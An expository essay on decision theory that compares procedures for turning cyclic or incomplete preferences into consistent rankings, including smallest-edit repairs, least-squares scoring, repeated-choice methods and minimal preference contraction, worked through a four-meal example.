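# Criteria for procedures that make inconsistent preferences consistent, and why some of them conflict

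## What does it mean to make inconsistent preferences consistent?

A preference is a comparison in which a person would rather have one thing than another. Decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, usually starts from someone whose preferences rank every option from best to worst. Actual people's preferences often don't form such a ranking. Someone may prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, or be unable to compare a with c. Psychologists, economists and mathematicians have devised procedures that turn such preferences into a ranking, but two procedures can produce different rankings from the same preferences. Choosing between procedures requires criteria, and some attractive criteria conflict, so no procedure can satisfy them all.

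### Preferences, ties and gaps

Given two options, a person may strictly prefer the first, strictly prefer the second, be indifferent between them, or have no judgement about how they compare. Indifference differs from the last case because it is a judgement that the options are equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. She does not find the two losses equal. If she did, a little extra damage to the pyramids would be enough to decide her choice, and it probably wouldn't be.

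Logicians define strict preference, indifference and gaps using one basic relation, weak preference, which means "at least as good as". A person strictly prefers x to y if they weakly prefer x to y but not y to x. They are indifferent if they weakly prefer each to the other, and there is a gap if they weakly prefer neither to the other.

Comparisons rank all the options in a single order, possibly with ties, if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, at least one is judged at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if x is judged at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is judged at least as good as z.

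Preferences are often incomplete, and this is often harmless. A person who must pick one of five objects and knows she likes the first best doesn't need to rank the other four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap: those where reflection would uncover one definite preference, those where it could lead to any of several, and those, as with the panda, that no amount of reflection would resolve. A procedure that fills the first kind of gap is estimating a preference the person would find on reflection, whereas one that fills the last kind is inventing a preference.

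Failures of transitivity are stranger. Line up 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before it. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, so a drinker may call every neighbouring pair equally good and still clearly prefer the first cup to the last. Strict preferences can go wrong too. In an example of Schumm's, a woman chooses between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and in each comparison the other two colours strike her as equal. The result is a cycle, a chain of preferences that returns to its start. (The example leans on the coffee: she finds the red ball in box 3 equal to both of the others, although she prefers one of those to the other.)

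Consistent preferences over gambles must meet two further requirements, continuity and independence. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern included these with completeness and transitivity in four axioms for preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Continuity requires that when someone ranks three lotteries, some mixture of the best and the worst is as good as the middle one. Independence requires that mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into two others never changes which of the two she prefers. Anyone who satisfies all four axioms behaves as if she gave each outcome a number, its utility, and ranked lotteries by their probability-weighted average utility. Many people violate independence by making the following pair of choices, known as the Allais paradox. They prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89 per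 cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, but they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. When the options involve no chance, continuity and independence do not apply, so only completeness and transitivity can fail.

### Options and arrows

Such preferences are easier to handle when drawn as a directed graph, with a dot for each option and an arrow from a to b, written a→b, wherever the person states a preference for a over b. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, a long study by niplav, a writer on the discussion forum LessWrong, is based on this representation. A single arrow between two options means strict preference, a pair of opposite arrows means indifference, and no arrow means that the person has not compared the two or cannot.

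In this representation, a strict ranking is a graph with exactly one arrow between every two options and no cycles. There are n! strict rankings of n options, since any of the n can come first, any of the remaining n − 1 second, and so on. That makes 24 rankings for four options and 3,628,800 for ten. niplav counts 2 to the power n² graphs in total, including those with arrows from an option to itself. For four options that is 65,536 graphs, of which only 24 are consistent in niplav's sense.

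Preferences can be inconsistent in two ways. If someone states a→b and b→c but nothing about a and c, her preferences have a gap, and adding a→c fills it without changing anything she stated. If she also states c→a, adding preferences can't make them consistent, and she has to drop at least one of those she stated.

A resolution procedure is a rule for dealing with both faults. Formally, let P be the set of all directed graphs on the given options and C the set of all strict rankings of them. A resolution procedure is a function f that assigns to every graph G in P a set f(G) of one or more rankings from C. The output is a set because the input may not determine a single ranking. For example, if a person with four options has stated only a→b, 12 rankings put a above b, and the input gives no basis for choosing among them. Some procedures instead return a ranking with ties. For these, C must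 also include rankings with ties, which increases its size for four options from 24 to 75.

Take four meals, a, b, c and d. A diner compares every pair and states six preferences: a→b, b→c, c→d, a→c, b→d and d→a. Perhaps she judged the first five pairs by taste and then, when d came up against a, noticed the prices. The first five fit together perfectly, with a above b above c above d. The sixth creates three cycles:

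- a→b→c→d→a
- a→c→d→a
- a→b→d→a

All the cycles pass through d→a, so the simplest repair is to reverse that arrow and rank the meals a, b, c, d. But d→a may be the comparison the diner is surest of. The ranking d, a, b, c keeps it but reverses b→d and c→d. The ranking b, c, d, a also keeps it but reverses a→b and a→c. The graph doesn't show how sure she was of any arrow or why she drew it, so a procedure that uses only the graph must choose among these rankings on some other basis.

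### Where the problem arises

Experimental psychologists met this problem early. In a paired-comparison experiment, a subject sees objects two at a time and picks one from each pair. The answers often contain circular triads, or cycles of three, and Kendall and Babington Smith measured a subject's inconsistency by counting them. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, objected that they had given no reasons beyond simplicity and convenience for taking the triad as the unit. The choice of unit matters in the example of the four meals. Two of the four triads are circular, which is the highest count possible with four options, yet reversing just one of the diner's choices would make her preferences fully consistent.

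Slater looked for the order that reverses the fewest of the subject's answers. Mass and colleagues (1995) explain that researchers want such an order because some models of measurement require transitive data, as do some applications in decision analysis, where the aim is to advise somebody.

The difficulty is more pressing in welfare economics, where economists commonly judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. *The Econ Within or the Econ Above* describes this as still the field's dominant criterion of welfare. The criterion breaks down for the diner, because whichever meal she gets, she prefers another. Behavioural economists, who study how people actually choose, have responded with the idea of "preference purification", which holds that the preferences people reveal are in some sense mistaken and should be replaced by a cleaned-up set. Different methods of purification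 may credit the same person with different interests.

People also revise their own preferences, often one at a time, which can leave them inconsistent. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* quotes, in an appendix, a 2022 essay in which Katja Grace imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. The agent notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, and it corrects this by valuing the two equally. But its preferences still form a cycle, because it prefers apples to bananas, now values bananas and pears equally (since it values both the same as oranges), and prefers pears to apples. This is one reason to want a procedure that takes in the whole graph of preferences.

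niplav's study grew out of questions about artificial agents. Theorists usually model such an agent as maximising a fixed utility function, but existing AI systems have no such function built in and their behaviour looks inconsistent. niplav gives several motives for studying how preferences could become consistent. One system may have to learn the preferences of a less coherent one, as when an AI assistant serves a gambler whose cyclic preferences predictably lose him money at the casino, although he otherwise cares about money. Designers may want agents with consistent preferences because these are easier to predict. An agent may also come under pressure from others that exploit its cycles through money pumps, series of trades that each look acceptable to it and together leave it poorer.

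The remaining, less familiar motive arises when an agent changes its picture of the world so much that its old preferences no longer refer to anything definite. Following de Blanc, niplav calls this an ontological crisis. In niplav's example, an agent prefers land animals to air animals and air animals to water animals, and then learns to sort animals into mammals, insects, birds and fish. If the agent carries its old preferences over to the new categories in proportion to how much the categories overlap, the resulting preferences contain a cycle that the old ones did not. The inconsistency comes from learning something, not from an error in the agent's original comparisons.

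In a shorter summary of the project, niplav (2023) says that it targets the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms "purely out of convenience", because they are standard in economics, and does not endorse them as an ideal. The longer text gives a 57 per cent chance that a better theory will replace them. Some theorists have deeper doubts about the target. Nurmi (2014), in *Are We Done with Preference Rankings*, holds that intransitive and incomplete preferences can have quite reasonable grounds.

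The study has appeared only on LessWrong and on niplav's own site, so no journal has reviewed its proofs. In it, niplav also says that the academic literature has not investigated its specific question. That is true at most of the question in its full breadth, since Slater's method already turned intransitive answers into the nearest order, and niplav relies on later work about that method. *From Incomplete Preferences to Ranking via Optimization* extends several ranking methods, including Slater's, to voters who leave some pairs uncompared, and tests them against an axiom. niplav adds a treatment of gaps and cycles together in one person's preferences, and measures two procedures against the same set of criteria. One procedure makes the fewest edits to the preference graph, and the other fits scores to it by least squares.

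### Why a procedure needs criteria

A good procedure has to meet criteria besides consistency, because consistency alone is easy to achieve. A procedure could ignore its input and always return the ranking a, b, c, d or, if ties are allowed, rank all the options equally. Both results are complete and transitive, but neither depends on the diner's preferences.

Social choice theory, which studies how groups combine their members' preferences, has long faced a similar task. Suppose one voter ranks three candidates x, y, z, a second ranks them y, z, x and a third ranks them z, x, y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z and two prefer z to x. This is a Condorcet cycle, and as *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) points out, no group ranking can then agree with every pairwise vote. Many voting rules still produce a winner. Theorists compare these rules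 by criteria, and they have proved that some criteria cannot all be met at once. The best-known example is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which applies to elections with three or more candidates. If a rule allows any candidate to win and makes no single voter a dictator, then some voter will sometimes get a better result by voting insincerely. Anyone who defends a particular rule therefore has to say which criterion they would give up.

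niplav borrows this way of working openly. The parallel even holds inside one head. A diner who weighs taste, price and health resembles a committee of three, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem by Steedman and Krause from 1986: no rule for combining such partial preferences into an overall order satisfies four plausible conditions and always comes out complete and transitive. There is a difference, though. A voting rule receives the separate ballots, while a resolution procedure receives only the arrows that the inner committee has already produced. Criteria about honest voting lose most of their point, and it matters more how much of the original graph survives.

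The summary by niplav lists seven criteria and reports that two of them are incompatible. Other literatures, on voting, choice data and rational trade, supply more. The main ones are these:

- identity: preferences that already form a ranking come back unchanged;
- neutrality: renaming the options only renames them in the answer;
- smallest change: as few stated preferences as possible give way;
- preservation: parts of the graph that were already in order stay in order;
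- a single answer, or at least a manageable number of them;
- speed: the computation stays feasible as the options multiply;
- pairwise independence: the final order of two options depends only on the stated preference between those two;
- resistance to exploitation: no series of acceptable trades leaves the person with what she had and less money;
- respect for the person's own reasons for each comparison.

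## What counts as the smallest change?

The smallest-change criterion, which sounds like the most natural of these, can't be applied until someone chooses a way to measure change. *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, niplav's early draft of the later study, frames the problem as choosing a distance between preferences and rankings, then returning whichever rankings are nearest. A different distance gives a different procedure, and several of these procedures give different results even for the diner's four meals.

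### Counting arrows

In the smallest-edit procedure, an edit adds or deletes one arrow, so reversing an arrow takes two edits. The distance between a graph and a ranking is the smallest number of edits that turns the graph into the ranking, which equals the number of arrows that appear in only one of them. The procedure returns every ranking at the smallest distance from the graph.

The obvious method is to measure the distance to all n! rankings and keep the nearest. niplav also gives a two-step method that shows more clearly what happens to the preferences.

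1. Delete a minimum feedback arc set. A feedback arc set is a collection of arrows whose removal breaks every cycle, and a minimum one contains as few arrows as possible.
2. Complete the order. Take an option that no remaining arrow points to, put it at the top, cross it out together with its arrows, and repeat with the options that are left. Where several options qualify, follow up each choice, since each leads to a different ranking.

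A graph may have several minimum feedback arc sets, in which case the second step has to start from each of them.

The diner's minimum feedback arc set contains only d→a. Deleting it leaves a→b, b→c, c→d, a→c and b→d. Nothing now points to a, so a ranks first. Among the remaining options, nothing points to b, so b ranks second, and repeating this step gives the single ranking a, b, c, d. If she had never compared b with c, deleting d→a would still break every cycle, but either b or c could come after a. The procedure would then return two rankings, a, b, c, d and a, c, b, d.

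The distance follows from a short count. Let |E| be the number of stated preferences and f the size of a minimum feedback arc set. Deleting that set leaves |E| − f arrows, and all of them survive into the ranking. A strict ranking of n options has n(n − 1)/2 arrows, so completing the order adds n(n − 1)/2 − |E| + f of them. Deletions and additions together come to

2f + n(n − 1)/2 − |E|.

For the diner, this is 2 + 6 − 6 = 2, since one change deletes d→a and the other adds a→d. If the diner had not compared b and c, it would be 2 + 6 − 5 = 3.

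niplav proves, through four lemmas, that the two steps always return the same rankings as a direct search for the smallest distance. The heart of the argument fits in a few lines. Take any ranking at all, and let r be the number of stated preferences that it contradicts. Those r arrows form a feedback arc set, because the others all point down the ranking, and arrows that all point down can't close a cycle. By the same count as before, the distance to this ranking is 2r + n(n − 1)/2 − |E|. Only r differs from one ranking to another, so the nearest rankings are those with the smallest r. That smallest value is f, and the two steps reach exactly the rankings that attain it. (One of niplav's lemmas gives a ranking n(n + 1)/2 arrows, as if each option also had an arrow to itself. The slip does no harm, since the proof only needs the number to be the same for every ranking.)

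For strict rankings, the relative weight of additions and deletions doesn't affect which rankings are nearest. niplav asks in a draft whether adding information to someone's preferences is a larger change than removing it, and a commenter suggested that a deletion might count one and a half times as much as an addition. If a deletion has weight p and an addition has weight q, the same formula gives a total of (p + q)r plus a constant, so changing p and q doesn't change the order of the totals.

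The relative weight of deletions and additions does matter if the procedure may return ties. Take the cycle a→b→c→a. Turning it into a strict ranking takes one deletion and one addition, while making all three options equal takes three additions. The three-way tie is the smaller change if a deletion has more than twice the weight of an addition.

### Fewest changes and no needless change

The ranking b, c, d, a reverses a→b and a→c. It is not the smallest edit, but both reversals are needed. If the diner reverses only a→b, the cycle a→c→d→a remains, and if she reverses only a→c, the cycle a→b→d→a remains. A ranking makes no needless change if no smaller subset of its reversals would remove every cycle. This is a weaker requirement than making the fewest changes, and people who ask for a minimal repair may mean either.

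If someone has strictly compared every pair of options, we can easily test whether a ranking reverses any of her preferences needlessly. The ranking passes if she stated a preference for each option over the one directly below it. If she instead preferred the lower of two neighbours, swapping them would restore that preference without changing any other. When a ranking passes, restoring any single reversed preference would create a cycle, because it would put a lower option above a higher one, while her preferences between neighbours lead from the higher option back down to the lower.

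Five of the 24 rankings of the meals pass:

| Ranking | Stated preferences reversed |
|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | d→a |
| b, c, d, a | a→b, a→c |
| b, d, a, c | a→b, c→d |
| d, a, b, c | b→d, c→d |
| c, d, a, b | a→c, b→c, b→d |

The choice among these five depends on how much the diner minds giving up each preference. Suppose each arrow has a positive weight that measures how much the diner minds reversing it. The ranking with the lowest total weight of reversals makes no needless change, since dropping a needless reversal would lower the total. Conversely, any of the five has the lowest total if the weights on its own reversals are small enough and all the others are large. So the five rankings are exactly those that some assignment of weights would favour. The smallest-edit procedure picks a, b, c, d from among them by assuming that the diner minds every reversal equally, which is reasonable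 for someone who has only the graph to go on.

### Fitting scores by least squares

The least-squares procedure gives each option x a score s(x) and reads the arrow x→y as a claim that the score of x exceeds the score of y by 1. The diner's claims can't all be true. Around the cycle a→b→c→d→a they would make the score of a exceed itself by 4. The procedure therefore chooses the scores that minimise the total squared error,

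Σ (s(x) − s(y) − 1)², summed over all stated preferences x→y,

and ranks the options by score. niplav adapts it from HodgeRank, a method that Jiang, Lim, Yao and Ye presented in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* for combining ratings from many people, each of whom may have rated only some of the options.

Setting the derivative for each score to zero gives one equation per option, known as the normal equations:

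Σ (s(x) − s(y)), summed over the comparisons of x with any y, = (arrows leaving x) − (arrows arriving at x).

In matrix form, the solution is s = −(OᵀWO)⁺OᵀWy. The matrix O has a row for each arrow, with −1 in the column of the preferred option and 1 in the column of the other. W is a diagonal matrix of arrow weights, and y lists the target score difference for each arrow. Here all the weights and target differences are 1. The superscript + denotes the pseudo-inverse, which is needed because adding the same number to every score leaves the differences between them unchanged. The pseudo-inverse selects, from the equally good solutions, the one whose scores average zero.

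If a person strictly prefers one option in every pair, the equations simplify, and each option's score is its wins minus its losses, divided by n. Meals a and b each win twice and lose once, so they tie at 1/4. Meals c and d each win once and lose twice, so they tie at −1/4.

The least-squares result keeps three of the diner's six preferences, a→c, b→c and b→d. Like the smallest edit, it reverses d→a, but it also turns a→b and c→d into indifference. This takes four edits, deleting d→a and adding a→d, b→a and d→c. Least squares therefore makes more edits than necessary, while the ranking a, b, c, d has a larger squared error than necessary.

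The error on each arrow is the stated difference minus the fitted one. It is 1 for a→b and c→d, 0.5 for b→c, a→c and b→d, and 1.5 for d→a. At every meal, the errors on the incoming arrows have the same total as the errors on the outgoing arrows. Sending a flow of 0.5 around each of the diner's three cycles gives exactly these errors. In general, the method splits the stated preferences into a part that scores can explain and a part made up of cycles, and it ranks by the first part alone.

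Both procedures return a ranking unchanged if the preferences already form one. The smallest edit does so because the distance is zero. The least-squares scores reproduce the order because each option has one fewer win and one more loss than the option above it, so with n options the scores fall by 2/n at every step. niplav reaches the same conclusion by arguing that the scores would fit the preferences perfectly, but they wouldn't. With a→b, b→c and a→c, a perfect fit would require a to score 1 above b, b to score 1 above c, and a to score only 1 above c, although the first two gaps add up to 2.

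### Speed

The smallest-edit procedure is hard to compute when there are many options. Finding the order that reverses the fewest answers, known as Slater's problem, is NP-hard, according to a 2010 paper by Hudry that niplav cites. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in time bounded by a fixed power of the input size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The smallest-edit procedure is at least as hard as Slater's problem, which is a special case of it. When every pair in the graph has exactly one arrow, each reversal takes two edits, so a ranking at distance 2k reverses k answers. The nearest rankings are then the solutions to Slater's problem. Finding just one nearest ranking instead of all of them is also hard, by Hudry's result.

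Least squares only requires solving a system of n linear equations, which takes time of order n³, so doubling the number of options multiplies the work by about eight. The difference in computing time hardly matters for an individual with a handful of options, because a computer can check every ranking of ten meals. But 20 options have about 2.4 quintillion rankings, which is too many to check one by one. Better exact methods can handle more options, but the ranking problem is NP-hard, and the running time of every known exact method grows steeply in the worst cases.

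### Several nearest rankings

More than one ranking can require the smallest change. Reversing any one arrow in a→b→c→a removes the cycle, so the procedure returns three rankings, (a, b, c), (b, c, a) and (c, a, b), all at distance 2. If a person has stated no preferences among n options, every ranking is n(n − 1)/2 additions away, and the procedure returns all n! of them.

To see what happens between these extremes, niplav ran the smallest-edit procedure on every graph with up to five options and on random samples of graphs with six and seven. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* gives these counts:

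| Options | Graphs examined | Average number of nearest rankings | Graphs with only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 (all) | 1.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 512 (all) | 2.625 | 28.1% |
| 4 | 65,536 (all) | 4.91 | 16.4% |
| 5 | 33,554,432 (all) | 9.43 | 9.9% |
| 6 | 90,927 (sample) | 18.1 | 6.2% |
| 7 | 1,580 (sample) | 36.4 | 3.6% |

The average number of rankings the procedure returns roughly doubles with each added option. niplav conjectures that this average grows without limit but could not prove it. The number of possible rankings grows much faster, so the procedure rules out a rising share of them. With five options it returns on average about 8 per cent of the 120 possible rankings, and with seven it returns less than 1 per cent of the 5,040.

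These averages treat all graphs as equally likely, but few people's preferences look like a random graph. In a random graph, a quarter of the pairs have no arrow and another quarter have arrows both ways, so half the pairs don't indicate which option should come first. If every pair has a strict preference, there are 64 possible graphs on four options, and they have 1.5 nearest rankings on average, compared with 4.91 over all graphs of that size. Of the 64, 48 have a single nearest ranking. The other 16 each contain a cycle of three with the fourth option above or below it, and have three nearest rankings. Most of the extra nearest rankings in the table come from missing comparisons and indifference.

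Least squares always gives a single answer if ties are allowed. All three options in the cycle score zero, and so does every option in an empty graph. If the output must be strict, breaking the ties in every possible way can again produce n! rankings.

A single answer can also hide how little the person has stated. Suppose the diner has stated only a→b. The smallest-edit procedure returns the 12 rankings that put a above b. Least squares scores a at 0.5, b at −0.5, and c and d, which she hasn't compared with anything, at zero. It therefore ranks a first, c and d tied in the middle, and b last. Her preferences don't place c or d relative to a or b. Their position comes from the convention that sets the average score of each unconnected group to zero.

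niplav suggests that a person who needs to act on several nearest rankings could treat them as ballots and apply a voting rule. This can help when the rankings mostly agree, but it doesn't resolve the cycle of three. Its three nearest rankings are the ballots of a Condorcet cycle, so a majority vote restores the original cycle. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, gives the three options equal totals.

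### Asking more than once

Reversals of stated preferences need not all count as equally large changes if there is evidence of how firm each preference is. One way to get this evidence is to ask for the same choice repeatedly. Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995), in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*, put each pair to the same judge an odd number of times, usually three or five, and treat a preference as firmer the more often the judge repeats it. They developed the method for patients with cancer of the larynx, who had to choose between surgery and radiotherapy. The patients compared outcomes in which a longer life came with worse speech.

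The method starts from the stable preferences, those the judge expressed every time, and adds everything that follows from them by transitivity. It then goes through the remaining majority preferences from firmest to least firm, again adding whatever follows at each step. If a weaker preference conflicts with what the firmer ones already imply, the method overrides it. If the stable preferences themselves form a cycle, the method stops. Maas and colleagues think such a cycle may be genuine and recommend looking at the data again before imposing an order.

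One of their examples has the same majority preferences as the diner's graph. Suppose she answers each question three times. She chooses b over c, b over d, c over d and d over a every time, but she chooses a over b and a over c only twice. The stable preferences imply the ranking b, c, d, a, which the method returns. Counting reversed arrows still favours a, b, c, d, which reverses her stable preference for d over a. Maas and colleagues explain that such answers could arise if the judge has a clear basis for the stable choices and guesses in the other two. On that account, reversing two guesses is a smaller change than reversing one firm preference.

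Counting individual answers leads to the same ranking, b, c, d, a, which contradicts four of the diner's 18 answers, while a, b, c, d contradicts five. Least squares can also use the repetitions, by setting the difference for each pair to her average answer, which is 1/3 for a over b and for a over c, and 1 for each of the other pairs. The scores then put b first, a and c level, and d last. So the same 18 answers lead to three different orders, depending on whether one counts reversed majorities, counts contradicted answers or fits scores.

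Giving firmness strict priority can let one preference override many that are only slightly less firm. Maas and colleagues give an example with 101 options and 11 repetitions. A judge always ranks 100 of the options in the same order. She prefers the remaining option, w, to the top one in seven of 11 trials, but she prefers each of the other 99 to w in six of 11. The method puts w first because the single seven-to-four majority takes priority over the 99 six-to-five majorities. Maas and colleagues concede that w looks more plausible in last place. A method that weighed the firmness of majorities against their number would avoid this, but somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each.

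The method runs in time of order n⁴, so it might replace an exact search. To test this, Maas and colleagues simulated judges who had a known true order but sometimes answered wrongly, more often when options were close together. The method found a ranking with the fewest reversals in 97 to 100 per cent of cases with five or seven options, about 81 per cent with 11, and 46 to 50 per cent with 15.

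The simulation's figures don't describe the fast method. Where that method would pick an eligible pair at random, the simulated version tried them all and kept the result with the fewest reversals, so it does not run in polynomial time. The simulation also made judges' answers less reliable on longer lists. It fixed the best option's score at 1,000 times the worst option's, so neighbouring options had closer scores in longer lists. Under the simulation's formula, a judge orders neighbours correctly about 85 per cent of the time with five options and 62 per cent with 15. Part of the decline therefore comes from worse answers, not only from longer lists.

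### Making room for a new preference

A person who has just changed her mind also has a reason not to treat all her preferences alike, because she wants to keep the new one. Alechina, Liu and Logan, in *Efficient minimal preference change*, study this case by analogy with belief revision, the part of logic that deals with giving up beliefs. In their example, Alice prefers apples to pears, pears to oranges and oranges to bananas, and has every preference that follows from these by transitivity. She then learns that bananas are far healthier than apples and comes to prefer bananas to apples. If a, b, c and d stand for apples, pears, oranges and bananas, her new preference d→a and the five old ones that don't directly contradict it are the same six preferences the diner has.

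The smallest-edit procedure would restore the order a, b, c, d by discarding d→a, the one preference that Alice has just formed. Alechina and colleagues instead hold d→a fixed. Alice must first give up a→d and ensure that it does not follow from the preferences she keeps. They call this a contraction, and a minimal contraction gives up as few preferences as possible.

The preference a→d follows from a→b and b→d, and also from a→c and c→d. Giving it up means deleting one preference from each pair as well as a→d itself, three deletions in total. In general, giving up a strict preference takes one more deletion than the number of options between the two it compares, and Alechina and colleagues prove that this many is always enough.

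The paper mentions two ways to remove every chain from a to d. Alice can give up a→b and a→c, or b→d and c→d. Giving up a→b and c→d also works, but giving up a→c and b→d fails because the chain a→b→c→d remains. Once she adds d→a, the three methods that work give the rankings b, c, d, a; d, a, b, c; and b, d, a, c. These are the three rankings that reverse two of the diner's preferences without needless change. Each takes two deletions, so the number of deletions can't decide between them. By convention, the published algorithm always deletes the arrows that point to the less preferred option. This puts bananas at the top here, but it isn't a finding about Alice.

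Alechina and colleagues characterise minimal contraction by six postulates:

- the result contains everything that follows from it;
- it contains nothing that was not there before;
- giving up a preference that the person did not hold changes nothing;
- the preference in question is gone, unless it is trivial, such as finding apples as good as apples;
- giving up either of two equivalent preferences has the same result;
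- the number of preferences lost equals the cost.

An operation satisfies all six postulates if and only if it is a minimal contraction. Most of the restriction comes from the sixth, which nearly restates the definition of minimal contraction, so the theorem is not an independent argument for minimal change. The theorem is useful in practice because it shows that the size of the loss is known in advance, and the algorithm that achieves this loss takes time proportional to the number of options.

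Giving up several preferences at once is much harder. Alechina and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, even when all the preferences are indifferences. Giving them up one at a time can delete more preferences than necessary. Suppose someone holds a→b, b→c and a→c and wants to give up a→c and a→b. If she starts with a→c, their algorithm also deletes b→c, and the next step deletes a→b, so she loses all three. She could have kept b→c by deleting a→c and a→b together. Their algorithm remains fast, however, if the preferences to be given up fall into groups of a suitable form that share no options.

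niplav counts only the arrows a person has stated, while Alechina and colleagues also count every preference that follows from them. Counting the implied preferences makes sense only if the person's preferences are consistent to begin with. The diner's cycle a→b→c→d→a runs through all four meals, so transitivity would give her arrows in both directions between every pair of meals, and all 24 rankings would be equally close to her preferences.

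### Statements that cover many comparisons

People often state preferences as general rules, such as preferring white wine to red with fish, whatever the dessert. One such statement produces many arrows between whole meals, and several statements may produce the same arrow. *Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences* (Rauer, Basu and colleagues, 2026) points out that deleting a minimum feedback arc set can therefore leave a graph that no selection of the original statements would produce, so the repair has to discard whole statements.

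The "smallest" change can naturally mean either discarding the fewest statements or losing the fewest arrows. In an example with five statements, discarding the fourth and fifth restores consistency, and so does discarding the third and fifth. Both repairs discard two statements, but the first loses four arrows and the second loses three. Rauer and colleagues prove that both problems are NP-complete, meaning they are NP-hard but a proposed solution is quick to check.

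They compared the two measures on randomly generated statements, merging three consistent sets each time as if three people had supplied them. In the simpler language they tested, discarding the fewest statements lost on average 1.06 times as many arrows as necessary. In the richer language, where a statement can declare some features irrelevant, the figure was 1.3. Minimising lost arrows discarded about 1.6 times as many statements as necessary in both languages. In one case with 468 statements and 4,024 arrows, discarding the fewest statements removed 158 statements and lost 1,870 arrows, while minimising lost arrows removed 256 statements and lost 1,720 arrows.

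On these data, counting statements is the better compromise, because minimizing that count also comes close to the minimum on the other measure, but minimizing the other measure does not bring the count close to its minimum. Real people's statements may overlap differently from random ones, however. The experiments also show that finding an exact solution can be feasible despite the hardness results. The exact algorithm solved that case in 66 seconds by one measure and 81 by the other, because it looked for cycles only as it needed them and because discarding one statement often breaks many similar cycles at once. An exact search for a minimum feedback arc set in a graph of about the same size took more than 10,000 seconds.

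## Which stated preferences can a procedure keep?

The smallest-edit procedure limits how many stated preferences a person loses, but it treats them all as equally important. She may care more about which ones she keeps than about how many. Ideally, a procedure would keep them all, and an exact condition determines when that is possible.

### When a ranking can keep everything

Each arrow x→y states a weak preference, which is strict if there is no arrow back. A ranking that may contain ties keeps all the stated preferences if it includes every arrow and leaves every strict preference strict. *Consistency, Choice and Rationality* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2009) calls such a ranking an ordering extension. Without the strictness requirement, the task would be trivial, since a ranking in which all options tie includes every possible arrow.

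The basic result dates to a 1930 paper by Szpilrajn. In the version for weak preferences, any transitive set of preferences has an ordering extension, however many gaps it contains. The proof closes the gaps one at a time. If the person has not compared x with y, we add x→y, along with an arrow from every option at least as good as x to every option that y is at least as good as. No new arrow u→v can contradict an old strict preference for v over u. If one did, y would be at least as good as v, v better than u, and u at least as good as x. By transitivity, y would already be at least as good as x, so there would have been no gap. With finitely many options, repeating this step eventually closes every gap. For infinite sets, the proof needs Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice.

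Szpilrajn's theorem assumes transitivity, but preferences can have an ordering extension without it. In 1976 Suzumura proved that an ordering extension exists if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one.

To prove one half, suppose there is a cycle from x through other options to y and back to x, and the last step, y→x, is strict. Rankings are transitive, so a ranking that includes all these arrows must put x at least level with y. It therefore can't put y strictly above x, as the last step requires.

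For the other half, we start with Suzumura-consistent preferences and add every arrow that follows from them by transitivity. This could turn a strict preference x→y into a tie only if a chain of arrows led from y back to x. Together with x→y, that chain would form a cycle containing a strict preference, which Suzumura consistency forbids. So every strict preference stays strict. The enlarged set is also transitive, so by Szpilrajn's theorem it can be extended to rank the remaining pairs.

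Suppose a diner is indifferent between a and b, prefers b to c, and has not compared a with c. Her preferences aren't transitive, since a→c is missing, but they are Suzumura consistent, and ranking a and b equally, above c, keeps them all. Now suppose she is indifferent between a and b and between b and c, but prefers a to c, as with three cups of increasingly sweet coffee. The cycle a→c→b→a contains one strict preference. No ranking can keep all three judgements, because the two indifferences would make a and c equal. She has no cycle made up entirely of strict preferences, so ruling out only those cycles would not guarantee a ranking that keeps every preference.

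If the procedure had to produce a strict ranking, it could keep all the strict preferences whenever these contain no cycle among themselves, because a strict ranking breaks every indifference anyway. The coffee drinker could then have the ranking a, b, c. Which preferences a procedure can keep therefore depends on whether an indifference counts as a judgement worth keeping or as permission to choose either order.

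The diner with six strict preferences among four meals has a cycle, so she must give up at least one preference. Bossert and Suzumura also prove that preferences over every pair are Suzumura consistent only if they are transitive. The theorem therefore gives new freedom only to people with gaps in their preferences, though it can give them a lot. According to a later extension of the theorem, if no chain of preferences connects any two options in a group, any order of that group fits into some ranking that keeps every stated preference. Someone who has stated only a→b, a→c and a→d can rank b, c and d in any of the six possible orders.

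A person whose preferences contain a cycle can keep all her arrows if she turns the strict preferences on the cycle into ties. For every arrow x→y that lies on a cycle, she adds the arrow y→x. Bossert and Suzumura prove that this gives the smallest Suzumura-consistent set of preferences that contains the original ones. All six of the diner's arrows lie on cycles, so all four meals end up tied. She keeps every weak preference, but she can no longer say that any meal is better than another. The ranking a, b, c, d instead reverses one preference and keeps the other five strict.

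### Preferences that need no repair

Identity is a mild criterion that requires a procedure to return the stated preferences unchanged if they already form a ranking. A procedure that failed it would change a person's preferences even when there was no inconsistency to remove. niplav also lists a weaker criterion, surjectivity, which requires only that every ranking be the output for some input. A procedure that reversed every ranking it was given would satisfy surjectivity but not identity.

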